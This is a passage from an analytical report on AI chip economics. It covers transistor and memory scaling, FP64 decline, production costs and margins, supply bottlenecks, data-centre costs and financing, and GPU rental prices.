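Higher density lowers the cost per transistor only if it rises faster than the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which the manufacturer prints the chips. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade-press estimates are about $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, $20,000 at 3 nanometres and $30,000 at 2 nanometres. At these prices, moving from 5 to 3 nanometres with Nvidia's 62% gain in density cuts the cost per transistor by about 27%. Moving from 3 to 2 nanometres would raise it by about 30%, because TSMC advertises a density gain of only about 15%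 on a typical chip. The calculation ignores faulty chips, and large customers may pay different prices.

On-chip memory has shrunk even less. Processors keep the numbers they are about to use in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits beside the arithmetic circuits and uses six transistors per bit. An SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process and N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre process. In the 2-nanometre process it covers about 0.0175. At 0.021 square micrometres per cell, one gigabyte of SRAM needs 168 mm² for the cells alone, about a fifth of the area of an H100. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, far more than could fit on the chip as SRAM.

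Individual dies stopped growing years ago. A lithography machine prints each die through a mask called a reticle, and one exposure covers at most about 858 mm². Tirumala and Wong list Nvidia's largest dies as 815 mm² in the V100 generation of 2017, 826 mm² in the A100 generation and 814 mm² in the H100 generation. With Blackwell, Nvidia got past the limit by joining two dies with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second, more than five times the rate between separate Blackwell chips.

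Even without the reticle limit, a single die of twice the size would be uneconomic. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−AD)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per 10 cm², a plausible value for a mature process, 44% of H100-sized dies would be perfect but only 20% of dies twice as large. Nvidia also builds in spares. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 of the basic arithmetic units called CUDA cores, while the boards on sale have at most 16,896, so the company can switch off faulty ones.

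Adding dies makes a chip faster but improves price-performance much less, because two dies cost at least twice as much to make as one. Combining dies saves money mainly because they share a package and need fewer connections between chips. Nvidia plans to go further with Rubin Ultra, which has four dies.

### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Matrix instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules on an older 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounts for 95% of the energy. A 16-bit matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, which reduces the overhead's share to 21%, and the share is 16% for the 8-bit integer version.

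This gain is close to its limit, because eliminating the remaining 16% would allow only about 19% more arithmetic for the same energy. Nvidia can still give each multiprocessor larger matrix units, as it did in Blackwell, but these use more transistors.

Shorter numbers save chip area and memory, and more of them can pass through the memory connection each second. However, a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scaling factor, so one group can hold very small values and the next very large ones. The factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and reduces memory use by a factor of 1.8 compared with FP8, instead of 2. A 2-bit format with the same scaling would take 2.5 bits per number, a further reduction by a factor of 1.8, but would leave only four possible values for each number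 before scaling.

Four-bit numbers can be precise enough to run a trained model. Tirumala and Wong report that Nemotron-4 340B, an Nvidia language model, scored 81.1 on a standard multiple-choice test in both a 16-bit format and the 4-bit format FP4. A smaller version scored 64.2 in the 16-bit format and 64.5 in FP4. These are Nvidia's own results on a single test, and they are weak evidence about training, where small errors can build up over many steps.

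Some layers of a model are also more sensitive to rounding than others, and Nvidia's software selects which ones to run at lower precision. Keeping the others at higher precision reduces the benefit. If 80% of a program's arithmetic runs in FP4 at three times the FP8 speed and the rest stays in FP8, the whole program runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/3), or about 2.1 times as fast as it would entirely in FP8.

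The extra speed from sparsity has also shrunk. Sparsity doubled the H100's rated speed, but it raises the B300's FP4 speed only from 15,000 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion without sparsity and 50,000 trillion with it.

### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory size and bandwidth, creating a bottleneck that engineers call the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, or about 17-fold per decade.

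A calculation known as the roofline model shows when it matters:

attainable speed = min(P, I × B)

A program's arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. If I is below P/B, where P is the chip's peak speed and B is its memory bandwidth, then bandwidth limits the program's speed.

| Chip and format | Peak speed, trillion operations/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | P/B, operations per byte |
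|---|---|---|---|
| P100, FP16 | 19 | 0.73 | 26 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 |
| B300, FP4 | 15,000 | 8 | 1,875 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

Multiplying large matrices, the main work in training, easily clears these thresholds. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and the chip has to move at least 3n² numbers, which gives 2n/3 operations per number. For n = 8,192 in FP8, which uses one byte per number, that is about 5,500 operations per byte.

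To generate text, by contrast, a language model multiplies each of its stored weights by a number and adds the result to a total for every token (a word or piece of a word). In FP8 that is two operations per byte read, so a B300 serving one user would run at 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its FP8 peak. Serving many users together lets the chip use each weight several times after reading it. The chip would need about 310 simultaneous requests to reach its peak, and more in practice, because it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. A company serving fewer users than that would gain nothing from a new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth.

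Without HBM, the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth would have grown faster. HBM bandwidth has grown 26.8% a year since Nvidia adopted it in 2016, about twice as fast as that of conventional graphics memory. Rubin's new generation of HBM has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B300's, which lowers the FP16 threshold below the H100's. The FP4 threshold has hardly changed.

### The decline of FP64

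Most scientific simulations use FP64, and for them Nvidia's top chips have become worse. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) gives these speeds in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | Ordinary circuits | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 37 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 200 (emulated) |
| AMD MI430X, due in 2027 | 288 | no separate figure |

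Nvidia's FP64 speed peaked with the H100 for matrix multiplication and with the B200 for ordinary circuits. Nvidia then cut it by 97% in the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes this as part of the tradeoff for 50% more FP4 speed, along with a cut in 8-bit integer arithmetic from 4,500 trillion operations per second to 300 trillion. AMD kept its FP64 circuits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's top chip of 2025 had 63 times the B300's FP64 speed.

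The roofline model shows which scientific programs run slower on a B300 than on an H100. One common step in simulations multiplies one list of numbers by a constant and adds another list. In FP64 this step does two operations for every 24 bytes moved, so bandwidth limits an H100 to about 0.28 trillion operations per second. A B300 can do 0.67 trillion, despite its weak FP64 circuits. The H100 is faster for programs that do more than about 0.37 operations per byte. Dense matrix calculations do far more than that, and the H100 can run them up to 54 times as fast.

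Nvidia's answer is to emulate FP64 with low-precision arithmetic. In one widely used method, software cuts the 53 significant bits of each number into about seven slices. Tensor cores multiply the slices in pairs, and the software scales and adds the products. Seven slices make 49 pairs, of which about 28 matter for the final precision. The chip therefore replaces each FP64 multiplication with dozens of low-precision ones, which is worthwhile only if it does those much faster. On a B300, the reduced 8-bit integer speed would limit this version of the method to about 11 trillion FP64 operations per second.

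For emulated FP64 matrix multiplication on Rubin, Nvidia advertises 200 trillion operations per second, six times the chip's own FP64 speed and three times what the H100 achieved. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* both caution that emulation is not a full substitute for FP64 circuits. Numbers in the same matrix row usually share a scale, so small values next to very large ones can lose digits unless the software adds more slices. Emulation also doesn't speed up programs that are limited by memory.

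Nvidia has started marketing to scientists again. In June 2026, it advertised a Rubin rack with 5,000 trillion native FP64 operations per second, although this takes about 150 chips at 33 trillion each. It has also announced Rubin HPC, a version for scientific computing due in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that it will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, compared with 28,672 in the current Rubin, but Nvidia has not disclosed its FP64 speed.

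Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and France's Alice Recoque project have chosen AMD's MI430X, while the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and Los Alamos National Laboratory are among the supercomputer centres that picked Rubin.

### Production costs and profit margins

Memory now dominates the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated component costs for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied them by production volumes:

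| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The rise in memory's share is larger than the uncertainty about memory costs alone, which gives a range of 48–56% before the rise and 60–67% after it. The ranges would overlap if the other components' costs were also wrong in the least favourable direction. Part of the rise reflects more memory in each chip, since the B300 has 3.6 times as much as the H100. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

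Processor dies account for a small part of an AI chip's component cost, so the cost per transistor affects prices less than its prominence in debates about Moore's law suggests. A 30% rise in the cost per transistor would add only about 4% to the component cost. These estimates cover only the chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* excludes servers, networking and buildings.

Buyers pay far more than the production cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sold, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). If the margin is m, then

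price = production cost / (1 − m)

so a margin of 75% means that the price is four times the cost. Nvidia's annual accounts show a margin of about 57% in the financial year that ended in January 2023, or a price of 2.3 times the cost. By January 2025 it had reached 75%. That change alone would raise the price of an unchanged product by about 70%. The margins cover the whole company, though, and some of the increase came about because datacenter chips grew to a larger share of its sales.

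Since then the margin has been roughly level, and the company expects it to fall to 71–72% as Rubin shipments grow. Higher production costs therefore explain more of the recent price increases than of earlier ones, but profit per chip is still rising. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that the price rose from about $35,000 for a B300 to $55,000 for Rubin. With margins of 75% and 71.5% respectively, production cost would have risen by about $7,000 and gross profit by about $13,000. If Rubin's margin is 65%, below the company average, the $20,000 increase splits almost evenly between cost and profit.

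The price is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts a 72-chip Rubin rack at $5 million to $7.8 million. At the lower end, much less of the increase would be profit.

High margins leave room for prices to fall even if the technology doesn't improve. At the same production cost, a seller that cut its margin from 75% to 50% would halve its price and double performance per dollar.

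## What limits how many AI chips are made and switched on

A faster chip adds to the world's computing capacity only once manufacturers can make it in large numbers and buyers have a building with enough power to run it. Sales of AI chips have multiplied every year since 2023, although at least one component was in short supply for most of that time. Packaging was the scarcest at first, and memory later. Electricity and borrowed money could become tighter limits than packaging or memory.

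### From wafer to working server

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC first prints the processor dies on a logic wafer. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then uses its CoWoS process to join the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with denser and shorter wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Server makers build the finished chips into racks, and a data-centre operator installs the racks in a building with cooling and a large electricity supply.

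| Stage | Main suppliers | Timing | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced capacity | About 16 weeks before the chip ships | Chip designers outbid each other |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 8 weeks before shipping | Memory makers sell out in advance |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before shipping | Finished dies pile up |
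| Servers | Assemblers such as Foxconn and Dell | After the chip ships | Chips stay in storage |
| Building | Data-centre developers | 1 to 3.6 years from first construction to one gigawatt | Servers stay in storage |
| Grid connection | Electricity utilities | Often starts before construction | Finished buildings lack power |

The timings for the three chip components come from Epoch AI's model of 2025 production and apply to existing production lines; adding lines takes longer. Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity in 2025 was therefore about twice that of 2024. The computing power of new chips grew 2.7-fold, so each packaged wafer must also have carried more computing power.

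Logic capacity is slower to build because a new factory for leading-edge chips usually takes several years. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more.

### Which component ran short

Chip designers don't publish how much packaging or memory they use, so Epoch AI works backwards from chip sales. It multiplies the number of chips built by the components each one needs, allowing for faulty parts and changes in inventory, and divides the result by total supply:

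share of supply used = Σ (chips of type i built × component per chip of type i) / total supply

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Their share fell to 80–85% as capacity grew. However, Epoch AI separately estimates that their share for all of 2025 was over 90%, so it is unclear how much the shortage eased.

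High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck during 2025. The share of HBM supply used by the four designers jumped in the first quarter, and by the second half of the year they were using almost all the HBM produced. Newer chips such as the B300 and Google's TPUv7 carry much more memory than the ones they replaced.

The jump in early 2025 is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because Chinese demand collapsed at the same time. When a large buyer leaves, the remaining buyers' share rises even if they can get all the memory they want. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls closed that market. Epoch AI attributes about 38% of HBM supply in that quarter to buyers outside the four designers, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling.

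The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them.

Stocks of unfinished chips could also reveal the bottleneck. If memory or packaging is short, a chip designer accumulates bare processor dies. Nvidia and AMD report the value of their unfinished goods but not the stage of production they have reached. Epoch AI assumes that half of the unfinished units are bare dies and half are already packaged with memory, so its model cannot identify the bottleneck.

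### Why logic wafers were a softer limit

The four designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The factories were still busy because smartphones, PCs and networking equipment need the same wafers, but AI chip designers could get more by outbidding those customers. HBM and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely to AI, so there were few non-AI customers to outbid for them.

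Epoch AI estimates that the global supply of wafers for chips sold in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million. In this version of the calculation, the four designers used about 12% of that supply, or roughly 400,000 wafers. To double their use, they would have had to take about 14% of everyone else's wafers. Doubling their use of HBM would have required new factories.

Chip designers could afford to pay more for processor dies. The dies are a small part of a chip's cost and margins are high, so paying twice as much for them would cost a designer only about 3% of the chip's selling price.

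This flexibility will shrink as AI takes a larger share of advanced wafers. Nvidia's move to the 3-nanometre process with Rubin adds to the demand from Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. If the four designers' needs doubled every year and supply stayed flat, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 48% in 2027. Supply will grow, but probably not fast enough to keep the share near 12%.

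### Growth in chip sales

Despite the shortages, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI attributes that faster growth to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the H100.

Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of AI chips rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. H100s made up nearly four-fifths of the later total. The earlier figure leaves out Google's chips for October 2022, so the true growth was slightly lower. Comparisons between late 2023 and early 2024 are less reliable because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, and these companies account for 25% of the total in the first three months of that year.

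Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

A substantial slowdown could go undetected in a series this short. Suppose the quarterly estimates scatter by about 10% around the trend, and an analyst compares growth in the first five quarters with growth in the next five. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.18 on a logarithmic scale. A fall in growth from 3-fold to 2.1-fold a year would then be barely detectable at the usual 5% significance level.

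Shipments can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful models. Broadcom's third-quarter total of 2 million H100-equivalents exceeded the whole industry's sales two years earlier.

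### Sales and installed capacity

New sales and the total stock of chips can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. The stock grew from about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to more than 15 million at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so about 10 million were added.

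If additions grew 2.5-fold to 25 million in 2026, the stock would grow 2.7-fold, from 15 million to 40 million. If additions stayed at 10 million, the stock would still grow by two-thirds. A slowdown in sales therefore takes time to affect the computing power available to users, and growth in the stock is a poor guide to whether factories are keeping up.

These totals are also somewhat higher than the capacity in use, because they include chips that haven't been installed and Epoch AI does not subtract retired ones. Retired chips add little to the totals for now because most of the stock is new. Chips that don't yet have a building to go in add more, but nobody publishes a count of them.

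### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index of agent capacity covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, according to its *Our latest work*.

Memory matters because a chip must repeatedly read its record of each conversation as well as the model's weights. Agents read long documents and keep track of their earlier steps, so their records are large. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a general request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and a long agent request as 128,000 of input and 1,000 of output, which makes the agent's record about 14 times as long. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that such records strain HBM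 capacity and force some data into slower memory.

Chips have gained memory bandwidth faster than expected from the 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The 4.6-fold figure covers a different period, so the match is only approximate.

Linking more chips together also frees memory on each one, because the linked chips can share a single copy of the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 600 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves 66 gigabytes per chip for agents' records. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,736 gigabytes, which leaves 280 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 has about twice as much memory as an H200 but more than four times as much room for agents' records.

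Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports an Nvidia benchmark in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 supported 1.4. The GB300 supported 41 times as many agents, although its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. The gap would be smaller for a model that left more memory free on the H200 server. The worldwide figure of 4.6 is also much lower because it includes older chips and chips from other makers.

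Estimates of how many AI agents can run at once depend heavily on the model and the task. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

### The cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Analysts measure large data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

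To combine the two, Epoch AI converts the construction cost into an annual amount:

annual cost = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where C is the initial cost, r is the return that investors require and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. In this model, each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%. These figures imply that roughly $24 billion of the initial cost goes on servers and networking and $14 billion on the site. The result depends strongly on how long the computing equipment lasts. With a lifespan of three years the total would be about $13 billion a year, and with seven years about $7 billion.

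In the model, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total cost, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and an overhead of 14%. Doubling that price would raise total costs by only 7%, so whether a company can get a large enough connection matters more than the price of electricity.

Among other cost estimates, S&P Global (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the figure as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. Some of the difference may come from whether "a gigawatt" means IT power or total power. Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is equivalent to $27 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt of total power if overheads add 14% to 40% to IT power.

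### Power equipment and construction times

Equipment that makes up a small part of the budget can delay an entire site. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the investment firm Bernstein that puts transformers at about 5% of the cost, generators and turbines at about 6%, and backup power supplies at about 4%. For a $38 billion site, the transformers would cost about $1.9 billion. If late transformers left everything else idle, the owner would lose about $630 million a month in capital costs, so a three-month delay would cost about as much as the transformers.

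Such delays are plausible because large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and large gas turbines can take longer. A company can avoid some of the wait by leasing sites that already have power. Anthropic's data-centre partner Fluidstack is using five sites from several developers, which lets it add capacity in different electricity markets at the same time.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies prefer to build in states such as Texas, which have plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would use about a quarter of Japan's power supply, or 90% of the UK's, so most countries could not host data centres on the American scale without greatly expanding their grids.

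Construction itself can be fast. Epoch AI found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment for about 200 megawatts at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse there.

However, these times leave out much of the wait for electricity. Epoch AI starts the clock when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or appears in permits, so it does not count earlier years spent securing a grid connection. It also assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing.

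### The largest sites

The 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. These were the five largest by IT power in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
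| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, because it runs Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at the start of November, but the order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that about a fifth of its power estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

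Comparing these figures with earlier projections gives some idea of how often construction runs late. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents at the start of November and Fairwater Atlanta to reach 740,000 by mid-June. Both were at or above those levels by late November. Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1 million in October, was behind, and Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity had barely changed since May. The available data don't show whether Meta was short of chips, power or finished buildings.

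The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the performance of the leading systems doubled more slowly, every nine months, and projected that the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030.

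Current construction plans fall short of the recent power trend. Doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size would give about 4.3 gigawatts by the spring of 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2.3. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has begun, so a larger one could still be built by then. But even the fastest recent projects took a year or more to reach one gigawatt, so builders would have to start soon.

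### Whether money will become the limit

Growth in spending explains much of the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026. Price-performance grew 40% to 49% a year over nearly the same period. Together, these rates imply that computing power grew 2.4- to 2.5-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Epoch AI also finds that the five companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

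Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew only 23% a year. On those trends, capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. A year later, the companies would be spending about $1.38 for every dollar they generated. They can cover the gap by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon had sold bonds.

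Lenders have also financed companies with much shorter records. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors later committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems and lent about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power.

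A separate company borrows money to buy the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most that 2.75-percentage-point difference to lenders, because the protected debt is also repaid first. Google backs the data-centre rent in a similar way.

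Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Its strongest evidence is the unprotected debt, because those investors accepted direct exposure to Anthropic, but that debt was only 13% of the money for the TPUs. The rest shows that lenders trust Broadcom as well as Anthropic, and a smaller borrower without such a partner could find it much harder to raise money. That may be why The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, based on a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

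The borrowing soon grew. Forkast, a news site, reported that private credit raised for Anthropic with Broadcom's backing reached $71 billion in two months. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. That would require up to about $900 billion in debt if the borrowing per gigawatt stayed roughly the same as in the first deals.

Demand for outside money is likely to grow as capital spending overtakes operating cash flow at more of the large cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's trends, this had already happened at Oracle by mid-2026 and was about to happen at Amazon. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year later. These companies may then compete with Anthropic for the same lenders.

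Supplier guarantees also concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell and Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would owe lenders money just as its own chip sales were falling.

If money became the limit, chip and memory makers would probably have unsold capacity and developers would leave powered sites empty. There was little sign of this in 2026, when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was sold out.

Spending growth could slow even if credit stays available. FactSet (2026) reports estimates of more than $690 billion in capital spending by the five large cloud companies in the 2026 financial year, up over 80%, and more than $900 billion by 2028. That implies growth of about 14% a year after 2026. If price-performance keeps improving by 40% to 49% a year, the computing power bought with those budgets would grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

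## What rental prices and rationing show about demand for AI computing

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the world's stock of AI chips was growing quickly. This suggests demand was growing faster than supply. However, published indices give different figures for how far rents have risen, and many customers couldn't rent chips at the listed price. By November 2026, contract rents on some of the newest chips were falling.

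### How a rental price forms

An hour's rent has three parts:

rent = share of the purchase cost + running costs + scarcity premium

The first two add up to what the owner needs to break even. The premium is whatever customers pay beyond that, and it turns into a discount when there are too many chips.

If an owner buys an H100 for $26,000, its estimated price in 2025, and rents it out 80% of the time for five years, the chip is rented for 35,040 hours. The owner must charge $0.74 an hour to recover its price. The chip also needs a server, and Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a new eight-chip H100 server at $324,438, or $40,555 per chip. The other costs below are based on Epoch AI's model of a large data centre and on the assumption that each H100, with its share of the other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

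| Cost | Dollars per rented hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rest of the server | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Financing the chip and server | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| Building and power supply, with financing | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| Electricity | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| Maintenance, staff and taxes | 0.05 | 1.88 |

The total is rough because it leaves out the network between servers and uses a dealer's asking price, which a large buyer would probably not pay. Cheah made a similar calculation in *$2 H100s* in 2024. An owner who spent $50,000 per installed H100 would lose money if the rent started below $1.65 an hour, assuming customers rented the chip all the time and the rent halved over five years.

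Actual rents can fall well below these figures. Once the chip is installed, leaving it idle doesn't recover the purchase cost, so the owner gains from any rent above the running costs (about 17 cents an hour here). In a shortage, the only upper limit on rent is what the computation is worth to the customer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that rents are far below this limit, because AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost.

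### H100 rents since 2023

H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, according to Cheah, and went for over $8 during the shortage of 2023. By the start of 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. In August 2024, customers renting a small number of chips for a few days or weeks could find them for $1 to $2.

SemiAnalysis has tracked the market since 2023. The table gives its prices in dollars per hour for on-demand rental, which customers can end at any time, and for one-year contracts. The composite index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines prices from many providers with surveys of contract prices.

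| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. SemiAnalysis' headline figures for one-year contracts are the midpoints of these ranges, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The October rent was about 10% below the $1.88 that the owner of a new system would need, and the March rent was 25% above it.

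An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its dense FP16 peak. Renting one therefore provided 2.1 × 10^18 operations per dollar in October and 1.5 × 10^18 in March, 28% less for the same chip. Computing speed per dollar of purchase price was still rising over those months, so a forecast based on purchase prices would have wrongly shown renters getting more computing per dollar.

The composite index barely moved while contract rents jumped. It gives extra weight to hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which seldom change list prices. On-demand sellers also tend to hold prices fixed and let the number of occupied chips vary. When every chip is taken, the old price can stay on the website even though no new customer can rent at it.

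SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models that companies run on rented chips. The memory shortage also contributed by making servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

### Rents in November 2026

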